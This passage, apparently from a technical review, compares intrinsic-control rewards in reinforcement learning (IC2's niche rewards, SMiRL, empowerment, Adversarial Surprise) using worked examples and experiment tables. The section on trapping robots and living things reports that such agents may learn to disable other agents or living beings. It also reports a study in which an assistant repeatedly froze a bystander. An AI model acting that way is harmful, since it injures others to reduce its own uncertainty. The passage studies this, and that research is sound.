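Rhinehart and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. The reward draws the current belief towards the record, which should narrow the range of states the agent encounters. It also favours a wider belief, which they expect to promote exploration and perhaps lead the agent to a broader niche, so they also call the reward "niche expansion". The idea seems to be that an agent penalised for any uncertainty may settle for the first small thing it can hold steady, while tolerating some uncertainty may let it find more things to control.

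But an agent can become uncertain in several ways, such as entering an unfamiliar room or turning away from a familiar one. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, so whether a wider belief leads to exploration depends on which is easier.

Neither reward can be positive, so an agent could increase its total reward by ending an episode early, as it could under SMiRL and the certainty reward. Episodes in IC2's experiments have a fixed length, so the agent cannot end them early.

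### Maxwell's demon

The comparison with Maxwell's demon explains why Rhinehart and colleagues want a narrow record. In their version, a container has two compartments joined by a massless door, and the gas molecules' motion is predictable only over short periods. The demon opens the door at the right moments until all the molecules are on one side.

Each molecule now visits fewer places, so the entropy of the gas is lower. The energy available to do work, called the free energy, is

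F = U − TS,

where U is the internal energy, T the temperature and S the thermodynamic entropy. At a fixed U and T, a lower S means a higher F. For example, confining a single molecule to half the container removes 1 bit of uncertainty about its position and raises the free energy by kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The demon seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, but the violation disappears once the calculation includes the demon's own information processing. (Maxwell's original demon sorted molecules by speed. Sorting them by position is closer to a later thought experiment, Szilard's engine.)

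The story shows why certainty alone isn't enough. A demon that only tracked the molecules would know where each one was, but the gas would stay unsorted and could do no extra work. Sorting requires both information and action, and it leaves a record that covers fewer states.

Rhinehart and colleagues expect that an agent that narrows its record will build up something equivalent to potential energy and so gain control over its environment. They leave a formal version of the argument to future work. That work might identify the environments where such agents behave well.

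The analogy is weakest on what the agent can do afterwards. Compressed gas can push a piston, but a stopped particle in TwoRoom doesn't help the agent do anything else. Tagging is also permanent, so the agent gives up whatever it might have done with a moving particle. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next, and by that measure the agent may have less control in a room full of stopped particles than it had before. Rhinehart and colleagues use "control" differently, to mean that the environment's state varies little.

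### Splitting the entropy of the record

The two niche rewards differ by exactly the certainty reward. At every step,

E[log q̄(z)] = E[log q̄(z) − log q_t(z)] + E[log q_t(z)],

or in words,

niche creation = visitation-KL + certainty.

This is the relation between cross-entropy, KL divergence and entropy again, with the signs reversed. It holds for any record q̄, as long as both niche rewards use the same one.

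Averaging over a whole episode shows what each reward penalizes. Let q̄ now be the final record, the average of all T beliefs. Because q̄ is itself the average of the beliefs, the average cross-entropy is simply the entropy of the record:

(1/T) Σ_t H(q_t, q̄) = −Σ_z q̄(z) log q̄(z) = H(q̄).

Splitting each cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence then gives

H(q̄) = (1/T) Σ_t H(q_t) + (1/T) Σ_t KL(q_t || q̄).

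The second sum is the mutual information between the latent state and time. Suppose we pick a step of the episode at random and draw a state from the agent's belief at that step. An observer who doesn't know the step has H(q̄) bits of uncertainty about the state. Once the observer learns the step, the uncertainty becomes the entropy of the agent's belief at that step, which averages to the first sum. The mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty. It is zero if the agent held the same belief throughout, and large if the agent was sure of different things at different times.

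The entropy of the record therefore has two parts, the agent's uncertainty and the change in its beliefs. The certainty reward penalizes uncertainty, the visitation-KL reward penalizes change, and niche creation penalizes both.

IC2 uses a running record because the final one doesn't exist until the episode ends. This makes the episode version approximate. At each step, the running record is the distribution that best fits the beliefs so far, so the running penalties never total more than the penalties under the final record. They can total less, because the penalty at each step doesn't account for places the particle will visit later. Training also gives later rewards less weight. With IC2's discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward at step 1.

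### One particle in four cells

A small example shows how far apart the rewards can be. At every step, a particle jumps to one of four cells with equal probability, possibly the one it is already in. The agent knows this rule and updates its beliefs exactly. An episode lasts four steps, and the agent does one of the following:

- It hides, so it never learns where the particle is.
- It watches the particle, which happens to visit all four cells.
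- It begins with a particle that it has already stopped and whose position it knows.
- It searches without success for one step, then finds the particle at the second step and stops it before it can jump again.

The table gives the average reward per step in bits, using the final record for the two niche rewards.

| What the agent does | Niche creation | Certainty | Visitation-KL | Information gain |
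|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Watches | −2 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Has already stopped the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches, then stops it | −0.99 | −0.50 | −0.49 | +0.50 |

The hiding agent has the same belief at every step, one quarter for each cell. Its record matches this belief, so the KL divergence is zero and all 2 bits of the record's entropy come from ignorance. The watching agent is certain at every step, but the cell it is certain about changes among the four. Its record is also one quarter for each cell, but all 2 bits come from change.

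For the agent that searches, the record combines one step of complete ignorance with three steps of certainty. The cell where it stops the particle, say A, gets a probability of ¼·¼ + ¾ = 13/16, and the other three get 1/16 each. The entropy of this record is 0.99 bits. The agent's uncertainty is 2 bits in the first step and zero in the other three, so it averages 0.50 bits. The remaining 0.49 bits of the record's entropy come from changes in the agent's belief. The agent gains 2 bits of information when it finds the particle and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.50 bits per step.

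In each row, the niche creation figure is the sum of the next two figures. Only about 9 percent of random four-jump runs visit all four cells, but over a long episode the particle spends about a quarter of its time in each cell. The run in the table represents such a long episode.

Using the running record doesn't change the hiding and stopped cases. Watching gives −1.15 bits under both niche rewards instead of −2. Searching and then stopping gives −0.85 under niche creation and −0.35 under visitation-KL. The order stays the same. The gap shrinks in longer episodes. For example, the running figure is −1.90 bits per step for a watched particle that spends 25 of 100 steps in each cell.

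### Ignorance without a penalty

The top row of the table shows a problem with IC2's main reward that Rhinehart and colleagues don't discuss. If an agent has exact beliefs and starts in a steady state of ignorance, its best policy is to stay ignorant. Hiding from the start earns the maximum visitation-KL reward of zero, the same as having everything under control, while searching for the particle and stopping it earns less. A longer episode reduces the difference but can't eliminate it, because the search always changes the agent's belief and later rewards can't rise above zero to make up for this.

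Suppose the agent looks once, the record stays fixed while it looks, and the model's probabilities are right. On average, the belief after the look then equals the prediction before it, so the expected niche creation reward doesn't change, while the expected certainty reward rises by the information gained. The visitation-KL reward is niche creation minus certainty, so its expected value falls by the same amount. Looking at the jumping particle therefore raises the expected certainty reward by 2 bits, leaves niche creation unchanged and lowers visitation-KL by 2 bits.

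Under niche creation, information is useful mainly for keeping something still, which is close to the aim of IC2. The running record adds a small direct benefit for looking, which fades over the episode. An agent that hides or watches loses 2 bits per step, and only stopping the particle helps. By this analysis, niche creation fits the paper's stated goal of low entropy in the latent visitation better than the reward the paper recommends.

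In a 100-step episode under visitation-KL, searching for one step and then stopping the particle lowers the reward by about 0.06 bits per step. Hiding doesn't lower it at all, while watching lowers it by about 2 bits per step. An agent that often comes across moving particles therefore has a strong incentive to stop them or hide rather than watch, but only a weak incentive to choose hiding over stopping. Under niche creation, the same search lowers the reward by about 0.08 bits per step and hiding lowers it by 2, so the agent has a strong incentive to search.

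Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *How to Explore with Belief*, encountered the same ambiguity while pursuing the opposite goal of getting agents to visit as many different states as possible. Their example is a rescue robot that has to cover unknown ground without knowing its exact position. If the robot were rewarded for the variety of its camera images, it could turn the camera without going anywhere. The researchers instead rewarded the entropy of states sampled from the agent's beliefs. This created what they call the hallucination problem, in which an agent can raise that entropy by staying unsure of where it is.

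In the four-cell example, hiding and watching both produce a record with 2 bits of entropy. An agent rewarded for the entropy of its record would get the same reward for losing track of the particle as for seeing it in four places.

Zamboni and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting a penalty for the entropy of each belief. They tested the method in small grid worlds of 25 or 36 cells, where the agent received a noisy reading of its position or learned only which room or side of the grid it was in. With exact beliefs, the penalty always led to faster learning or better final coverage than the same method without it. It also made the agent less sensitive to errors in its beliefs.

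Subtracting the average belief entropy from the entropy of the record leaves the part due to change. The method of Zamboni and colleagues therefore rewards roughly what the visitation-KL reward penalizes. The match isn't exact, because they measure the entropy of sampled states and can vary the weight of the penalty. Subtracting belief entropy stops an agent that seeks variety from earning reward by being confused, but it also lets an agent that avoids variety stay confused without penalty.

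### Adding information gain

Rhinehart and colleagues also test the plain sum of niche creation and information gain. In the four-cell example, this sum gives −2 bits per step for hiding, so it discourages ignorance. Watching gives −2 bits from niche creation and +2 from the information in each new sighting, for a total of 0, the same as having already stopped the particle.

The tie depends on the particle being completely unpredictable. The earlier particle, by contrast, either stays put or moves to the next cell, with equal probability. Over a long episode, niche creation still gives a watching agent −2 bits per step, but each sighting provides only 1 bit. The total for watching is therefore −1 bit per step, so stopping the particle is better.

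Over a long episode, an agent can't learn more per step by watching than the entropy of the record. Stopping an object therefore gives a higher sum than watching it if the object's past helps to predict its future. The two are equal only for objects that jump about like the particle in the table. The particles in TwoRoom bounce off walls, so stopping them should give the higher sum. These comparisons also depend on giving the two rewards equal weight. With more weight on information gain, watching a jumping particle would be better than stopping it.

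### Why trained agents might still search

An agent trained on the visitation-KL reward will not necessarily hide. The analysis assumes exact beliefs, an agent that starts out ignorant, and a policy that has found the best available behaviour, and IC2's agents may differ on all three points. The following explanations are plausible, but Rhinehart and colleagues did not test them experimentally.

An agent may see a moving object before it can hide. Its belief then starts out sharp and spreads once it looks away, and the visitation-KL reward penalizes this change. In the four-cell example, an agent that sees the particle at the first step and then looks away earns −0.38 bits per step, whereas stopping the particle at that step earns zero. One accidental sighting can therefore make stopping the better choice. Such sightings are hard to avoid in two of the three environments. The 3D environment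 is a single open room that the agent shares with the box, and in Doom the player can't leave the centre of an arena while monsters approach.

A learned model's belief may also change when the agent has learned nothing. IC2's model carries its uncertainty forward in five sampled guesses, and if different guesses dominate at different steps, the belief about a hidden particle will change from step to step. In the extreme case, the belief rests on a single guess that jumps between all four cells. The penalty for hiding under visitation-KL is then 2 bits per step, the same as for watching, so this flaw in the model would remove the advantage of hiding.

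Sampling also adds noise to the reward. Computing the niche rewards exactly is impractical because the latent state has too many possible values to sum over, and the logarithm of an averaged belief doesn't split into a separate term for each latent variable. The rewards are therefore estimated from samples. The noise needn't bias the reward toward any particular behaviour, but it could easily hide a difference of 0.06 bits per step.

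Finally, the control policy starts out acting almost at random. In a busy room it will tag some particles by accident, and its reward will tend to improve afterwards. To learn to hide, it would have to reach a quiet place and stay there long enough for its reward to change noticeably. Training may therefore settle on tagging even if hiding is slightly better.

The latent state can also have the opposite effect, because it has to record whatever the model needs to reconstruct the image, which can include where the agent is and which way it is facing. The agent's own movements then count as change, so both niche rewards give it some reason to stand still. Training an agent with exact beliefs in a world as small as the four-cell example would help to separate these effects.

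Rhinehart and colleagues show how the rewards change during selected episodes in the 3D room. Both niche rewards fall as the agent moves towards the box to trap it against a wall. They rise again once the box is trapped, and in a long enough episode the reward from this stable period makes up for the earlier drop. When the agent freezes the box instead, information gain stays low and all the other rewards are high.

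The four-cell example gives a similar pattern for an agent that searches and then stops the particle. With the running record, its visitation-KL rewards are 0, −0.68, −0.42 and −0.30. The reward is lowest when the agent finds the particle, because its new belief then differs most from the record. The reward rises again as the record accumulates beliefs like the new one. An agent that gave much less weight to later rewards would have little reason to start searching.

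### Trapping other robots and living things

A niche reward gives an agent the same incentive to stop a moving object whether the object is a box, a robot or an animal. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with niche-based rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. They warn that without safeguards, such an agent might also learn to trap or destroy living things. But they say the agent might cooperate instead if it estimated that this would better avoid future uncertainty.

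The split between ignorance and change shows how narrow this exception is. If another robot cooperated by announcing its route in advance, the agent would always know its position and would earn the full certainty reward for it. But a robot that patrols four cells on a known schedule still adds 2 bits per step to the record, so a niche creation agent would gain by stopping it. Cooperation would be worth more than stopping the other robot only if it prevented more change than it caused, for example by keeping two other particles still.

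Under the visitation-KL reward, the agent has one harmless option, which is to stay away and not know where the others are. Under niche creation, staying away from a randomly moving animal lowers the agent's reward as much as watching it does, so the agent has more reason to interfere.

Experiments with other objectives have produced similar behaviour, though no recent study has put IC2's rewards into a world with other agents. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one simulated user in a 5-by-5 grid world that also contained a bystander. The assistant earned reward either for the user's empowerment or for advancing the goal it inferred the user to have. Neither reward included the bystander. They then checked whether the bystander had less influence over its own future than with an assistant that acted at random. The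 table shows how often this happened, with 100 random layouts in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Freezing, a temporary version of tagging, held the bystander in place for three steps. In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. They suggest that the assistant with an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise that it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so they think it gives the assistant less reason to interfere.

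If they are right, an agent can harm others because their movements get in its way, even if it isn't rewarded for the harm. But what the second half of their explanation describes wouldn't protect anyone from a niche-based agent. The agent in the four-cell example also expects random movement and has a perfect model of it, yet it still gains by stopping the particle.

The assistant also did harm without freezing anyone. In some layouts it stood on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In another it left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because moving the box would never have helped the user. When Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the combined empowerment of both people, the bystander gained influence in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, with no significant change in the rest. The new reward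 also led the user to score significantly fewer points.

Cooperation between agents that each seek their own control may depend on their relative strength. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each pendulum's controller chose the turning force that would most increase its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own future angle. The controllers calculated these forces from the known physics rather than learning from experience. When one pendulum was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did.

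In a second version, one controller maximized the other pendulum's empowerment instead of its own. The helped pendulum could then stand upright at strengths where it could not alone. Shah and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the agents' relative strength and on whose empowerment each one maximizes. Belikov, reasoning from biology, similarly guesses that agents maximizing their own empowerment will compete and dominate one another, though they may sometimes cooperate. He notes, however, that a group's joint empowerment doesn't automatically increase when each member pursues its own.

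Both cases concern empowerment, which rewards an agent for having options. A niche reward instead rewards stability, so work on agents that regulate their own internal state, such as an energy level, may be a closer comparison. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports that simulated agents of this kind didn't help a partner when they could only observe its internal state. They began to help when the researchers linked their internal state to the partner's, so that the partner's distress also disturbed them.

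Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same in a small artificial agent that could eat food or pass it to a partner. In a one-step version of the task, the agent switched from eating to passing once the link's strength reached about 0.91. In a longer task, linked agents fetched food and carried it to the partner, but stopped when Sanyal removed the link or scrambled the partner's signal. When the agents used up energy faster, helping didn't always save the partner, even with the link.

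A niche-based agent's reward does depend on other animals, but on how predictable they are rather than on their welfare. Another animal's position is part of the agent's latent state, so the animal's movements lower the reward. Its hunger or pain affects the reward only if the model represents it, and then only through how much it varies or how uncertain the agent is about it. The agent would therefore get more reward from a goat that is always hungry in a small pen than from one that wanders and feeds.

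## What agents trained on each reward did

The four-cell example shows what each reward favours when an agent has exact beliefs and finds the best policy. Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents with learned beliefs and imperfect policies, and some of the results contradict those calculations. The niche creation agent often avoided moving objects, although the calculations predicted that it would look for them. In theory, the visitation-KL agent could have hidden without losing any reward, but it went out and stopped the objects.

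### Four worlds and two yardsticks

The experiments used two versions of TwoRoom and two 3D worlds:

- The small TwoRoom has 5 by 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees 3 by 3 cells.
- The large TwoRoom has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees 5 by 5 cells.
- In the 3D room, a box bounces around while the agent turns in steps of 20 degrees and moves forward or backward. The agent can freeze the box when it is close, or pin it by standing in its way. Episodes last 150 steps.
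- In the Doom task *DefendTheCenter*, monsters approach a player who stands fixed in the middle of a round arena. The player can turn left, turn right or shoot, but can't do nothing.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds. After five million environment steps, they ran each policy for 50 episodes. They measured how much the agent controlled the moving objects, how often it saw them, and how widely their true positions varied over an episode (the entropy of the true state).

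Two other policies serve as points of comparison. One picks actions at random, and the other, the "oracle", has information that the other agents lack. In TwoRoom and the 3D room, the oracle is a script that reads the true state, walks to the nearest moving object and freezes it. In Doom, it is a network trained on the game's own score.

| Agent | Small TwoRoom: particles stopped | Large TwoRoom: particles stopped | 3D room: time box captured | Doom: monsters killed |
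|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitation-KL (IC2) | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| State information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

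The random policy does surprisingly well. In the small TwoRoom it presses "tag" about once every six steps, and its view can cover 9 of the 25 cells, so it stops most particles without aiming. Only the visitation-KL agent beat the random policy in all four worlds. Agents trained on the five rewards from niche creation down to empowerment controlled less than the random policy in 18 of 20 comparisons.

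An agent can tag fewer particles than a random policy just because training favours other actions. But each agent's policy starts out nearly random, so the agent must have tagged many particles early in training. If tagging had clearly raised its reward, it would probably have kept tagging.

### Freezing the box and pinning it

The visitation-KL agent closed about 92 percent of the gap between random and oracle in the small TwoRoom, about half of it in the large one, and a little less than half in the 3D room. In Doom it killed as many monsters as the oracle, which had trained on the game's score. It typically kept turning in one direction and shot the monsters as they came into view.

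In the large TwoRoom, the results are weaker on the entropy measure, which is closest to what the method is meant to reduce. The visitation-KL agent brought the entropy of the particles' positions down to 3.13, compared with 3.40 for random and 1.02 for the oracle, so it achieved only about a tenth of the oracle's improvement over random. Small differences in this measure probably mean little here. Agents that stopped no particles scored 3.32, while the information gain agent stopped a quarter of them and scored 3.58, even though stopping particles shouldn't spread out their positions.

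The agent trained on niche creation plus information gain exerted more control than the visitation-KL agent in the large TwoRoom and the 3D room. In the 3D room, the visitation-KL agent tended to walk up to the box and freeze it, while the combined-reward agent tended to pin it against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Both count as capture, but the box's position varied more with the combined-reward agent, which had an entropy score of −0.06, against −0.96 for the visitation-KL agent. (Entropy can be negative for continuous positions, and lower still means less variation.) Some of the combined-reward agent's training runs also went badly, which raised its average entropy.

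Rhinehart and colleagues guess that the second agent leaves the box some room to move because the remaining motion yields information gain. Their plots of selected episodes fit this guess, since information gain rose while the agent was trapping the box and stayed low when the agent froze it. But a box bouncing in a narrow gap should be easy to predict, so an agent with a good model would learn little from watching it. The guess is therefore most plausible if the agent's model predicted the bounces poorly. Retraining the agent with less weight on information gain would be a simple test, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

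In Doom, the agent trained on the same combined reward made no kills. It watched the monsters much as the information gain agent did, and Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that information gain outweighed niche creation. Their summary says that the combined reward led to a high degree of control in every environment, but their detailed discussion shows that this is wrong for Doom. The four-cell example suggests a possible reason, since the sum of the two rewards doesn't favour stopping an object over watching it when the object moves completely unpredictably. The monsters move partly at random, so they are closer to that case than a bouncing box is.

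### Watching without interfering

The share of time that objects were in view helps distinguish agents that watched from agents that hid. For Doom, the table gives the average number of monsters in view instead.

| Agent | Small TwoRoom | Large TwoRoom | 3D room | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitation-KL (IC2) | 66% | 46% | 67% | 0.94 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 94% | 50% | 88% | 1.16 |
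| Niche creation | 46% | 0% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Certainty | 1% | 0% | 16% | 0.92 |
| State information gain | 55% | 23% | 54% | 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 27% | 9% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0.86 |
| Random | 28% | 14% | 16% | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 91% | 46% | 96% | 0.80 |

The information gain agent saw moving objects more often than the random policy did in every world. In Doom, it turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth around it and almost never fired. In a related Doom task, *DefendTheLine*, the reward was high when a monster appeared nearby and low when a monster disappeared after a shot, because the model could predict the disappearance. Killing a monster therefore removed something the agent was rewarded for watching.

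Rhinehart and colleagues say that this agent observes without interfering, which is clearly true in the small TwoRoom and in Doom. In the other two worlds, it stopped or captured objects about as often as the random policy, so it neither sought nor avoided control.

### Agents that looked away

In the small TwoRoom, the certainty agent had particles in view 1 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the random policy, so training must have steered it away from them. Avoiding particles would make little sense if the agent's beliefs were exact, because looking at a particle makes the agent more certain of the particle's position on average, and losing sight of it afterwards leaves the agent no worse off than if it had never looked.

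The most likely explanation is an error described earlier, in which the model assigns too little uncertainty to particles out of view, so the agent loses no reward by looking away. A moving particle in view may then be the main source of uncertainty. This is a guess without a test of the model's beliefs.

The same error would explain the niche creation agent's behavior. In the large TwoRoom, it stopped no particles and almost never saw one. In Doom, it shot the monsters that were visible at the start, then alternated between turning left and right. The player has to act at every step, so alternating turns kept the agent's view on the part of the arena it had just cleared. It had fewer monsters in view than any other agent, including the oracle. The certainty agent behaved similarly but killed fewer monsters and saw more of them.

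Niche creation applies the SMiRL reward to beliefs instead of observations, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that change. The niche creation agent controlled more than the SMiRL agent in the small TwoRoom and in Doom, and less in the other two worlds. Computing surprise on beliefs was therefore not enough to stop the agent from looking away.

Removing the certainty term did help. Niche creation equals visitation-KL plus certainty, so the first and third rows of the tables show the same reward without and with that term. Adding it reduced control in all four worlds, from 95 to 50 percent in the small TwoRoom and from 58 percent to zero in the large one. Rhinehart and colleagues think the visitation-KL agent explores more because its reward tolerates uncertain beliefs. The results also fit another explanation, that the certainty term falsely rewarded the agent for not looking. Computing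 the rewards from exact beliefs could separate the two, because if certainty still reduced control, a faulty model couldn't be the reason.

### Did SMiRL hide?

Rhinehart and colleagues gave SMiRL the agent's images instead of the full state, and say the resulting agent tends to hide. It controlled less than the random policy in all four worlds, but in three of them it had objects in view about as often. In the fourth, the large TwoRoom, it had objects in view 9 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the random policy. By this measure, the certainty and niche creation agents hid more than the SMiRL agent.

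*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) cites the IC2 paper for the claim that an agent rewarded for accurately predicting its next observation may sit forever in front of a blank wall. The dark room argument shows that the reward allows this, but the averages show a weaker tendency.

### Empowerment

The last baseline rewards a different kind of control. The idea dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a measure that could tell any animal or machine which situations to prefer. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all provide more options. Empowerment measures these options as the largest amount of information that an agent could send to its own sensors through its actions:

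𝓔 = max I(A; S_{t+n}),

where A is a sequence of n actions, S_{t+n} is the sensor reading n steps later, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions at random.

Suppose an agent can step in four directions or stay put, and every position looks different. On open floor its five actions lead to five distinguishable views, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner two of the steps fail, which leaves three views and 1.58 bits. In the middle of an empty room where every view is blank, empowerment is zero even though the agent can still move, because Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make one of your neurons fire, but if you never perceive the result, you won't know you have this control.

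Empowerment and the niche rewards can conflict over whether to tag a particle. If the agent on the open floor can also see a moving particle and predict its motion, the "tag" action produces a sixth distinguishable view and raises empowerment to 2.58 bits. Once the particle is tagged, tagging it again looks the same as staying put, so empowerment falls back to 2.32 bits. An agent maximizing empowerment would therefore keep the particle in view without tagging it.

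In the small TwoRoom, the baseline saw particles more often than the random policy but stopped none. In the large TwoRoom, it neither saw nor stopped any. Its results in the 3D room were close to random. In Doom, it killed slightly more monsters than the random policy, which put it second among the trained agents, behind IC2.

These results reflect one way of estimating empowerment more than empowerment in general. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) developed the estimator in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* to keep systems such as pendulums balanced upright, an unstable position where empowerment tends to be high. Their method compresses images and action sequences into short codes, then learns a matrix that predicts the code of the later image from the code of the actions. It can then calculate empowerment efficiently from that matrix.

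Rhinehart and colleagues applied this estimator to the current image, while their own rewards used beliefs that carry information from earlier images. The comparison therefore changes the agent's memory as well as its reward. An estimate based on beliefs about hidden objects might have produced different behaviour. Empowerment over several steps also has no agreed definition, as Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*.

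### How much weight the results can bear

Each reward had only three training runs, so the 150 test episodes measure those three policies accurately but are weak evidence of how further runs would turn out. For example, the niche creation agent's 50 percent in the small TwoRoom could mean that every run learned to stop one of the two particles, or that one run learned to stop both, one learned to stop one and one learned nothing. Large differences such as 95 against 6 percent are hard to attribute to chance, but the order of the two best rewards in the large TwoRoom could easily change with more runs.

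The worlds also make control easy to discover. One press of a button stops a particle for good, and the busy room contains little else to do. Rhinehart and colleagues reasonably built their own environments, because common benchmarks rarely hide much from the agent. But the results don't show whether the visitation-KL reward would lead an agent to control that takes many coordinated steps, such as building the fence around the goat. Doom is the best evidence here because the task already existed, although there too a single action removes the source of surprise.

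Rhinehart and colleagues suggested causes for the agents' behaviour after observing it, but they did not predict the behaviour or run further experiments to rule out other causes. A failure in their IC2 experiments can come from the reward, the learned model or the training of the policy. Viteri and colleagues calculated the best policies for empowerment and several other rewards exactly, so the failures of those policies come from the rewards themselves.

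No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison since 2021. *Intrinsic Control of Variational Beliefs in Dynamic Partially-Observed Visual Environments* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a workshop paper on the same project, so it doesn't count as a second test. Lidayan and colleagues use IC2 only in a classification of rewards, where they group it with empowerment as a reward that both encourages an agent to gather useful information and discourages it from entering situations it might overrate.

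*From Curiosity to Competence* reports the closest later experiment, in which a DreamerV3 agent received the state information gain reward in grid worlds with randomly moving walls. The agent followed the random movements, stayed near its starting area and rarely reached the goal, even though its observations were varied. This supports the finding that information gain leads agents to watch. The empowerment agent kept to open areas away from obstacles when the world was predictable, and roamed when it wasn't. The agents could only turn and move forward, not freeze anything, so the study couldn't test whether a reward for familiar beliefs makes an agent stop things from moving.

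## Combining, alternating and replacing the rewards

A surprise minimizer can master Tetris but stands still in a quiet maze, where a novelty seeker does much better. One obvious remedy is to give a single agent both rewards. If both use the same measure of surprise, though, adding them achieves nothing. With weights a and b, the sum of the surprise-avoiding reward, log p(s), and the surprise-seeking reward, −log p(s), is

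a·log p(s) − b·log p(s) = (a − b)·log p(s).

If the SMiRL reward has a weight of 1 and the opposing novelty reward has a weight of 0.4, the agent receives 0.6 times the SMiRL reward, which ranks policies in the same order as the SMiRL reward alone. Swapping the weights makes the agent seek only novelty, and with equal weights every policy receives a reward of zero. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) also point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that a sum still either maximizes or minimizes surprise.

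A sum can work if its two terms measure different things, as in SMiRL with a novelty bonus or the sum of niche creation and information gain. Three later methods keep one measure of surprise and assign the goals of maximizing and minimizing it to different policies, different halves of an episode or different episodes. A fourth later method, PRIME, splits surprise into a part that the agent can learn to predict and a part that it can't.

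### Adversarial Surprise: two policies in one body

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) trains two policies that take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy receives log p(o), the SMiRL reward applied to observations. The Explore policy receives the negative of the Control policy's reward on its next turn.

Explore is therefore rewarded for leaving the agent in a place that Control can't quickly make calm, and gets nothing for surprise during its own turn. A noisy television brings Explore little reward if Control can walk away from it or switch it off. Control can't hold the agent in a dark room for good, because Explore keeps taking it out. The reward counts only the second half of Control's turn, so Control can take the agent through some surprising states early on to reach a calmer place.

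Fickinger and colleagues also proved that the game makes the agent cover its environment. They assume that one hidden state can produce many images, but that each image can come from only one state. The entropy of the images then has two parts:

H(images) = H(states) + average H(images | state).

Suppose there are four rooms. Three of them each show a different image that never changes, and the fourth has a television that shows one of eight other images at random. An agent that maximizes image entropy spends equal time on each of the 11 images, so it spends 8/11 of its time, or about 73 percent, in the television room. An agent that minimizes image entropy stays in one of the other three rooms.

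In the game, Control always ends its turn in a state with as little image noise as possible, so the second part of the sum is constant. Explore can then increase the total only by forcing Control to end in different quiet states. The theorem is that for every state in the environment, the agent visits some state within T steps of it, where T is the length of Control's turn. The proof assumes that both policies play optimally, that Control can always reach a quiet state with certainty in exactly T steps, and that the agent can get back from a quiet state about as quickly as it got there.

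This guarantee can be weak. If one quiet room lies within T steps of everywhere, an agent that only returns to that room meets the guarantee. The theorem's condition on images also excludes TwoRoom, where one image can correspond to many states.

The experiments support the idea more directly. In a grid world with four rooms, some empty and some full of flashing lights, the agent visited every room during training and visited more rooms per episode than agents trained with SMiRL or random network distillation (RND). The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

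Another test placed the agent in a noisy room next to a dark one. Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control again. The behaviour developed in three stages:

1. Control learned to walk to the dark room.
2. Explore learned to go back to the noisy room and stand as far from the door as possible, which left Control too little time to escape before its reward began to count.
3. Control learned to shut the agent inside the dark room during its first turn, so that Explore had more trouble getting out.

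The benefit of shutting the door comes a whole turn later, so this control takes more foresight than tagging a particle. The second stage also shows that the protection against noisy televisions depends on the length of the turns. Explore earned reward from noise once it found a spot that Control couldn't leave in time.

Fickinger and colleagues then trained agents on four Atari games and Doom's *TakeCover* without showing them the score. Adversarial Surprise scored higher than four other methods in Doom and in three of the Atari games. However, they ran six seeds per method and plotted only the best three, so the comparison reflects each method's better runs rather than its typical performance. They also report that SMiRL did well in Freeway, where the surprise minimizer trained by Hugessen and colleagues scored zero, so implementation details can evidently matter as much as whether the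 reward encourages or discourages surprise.

### Mixture of Surprises: two modes on a schedule

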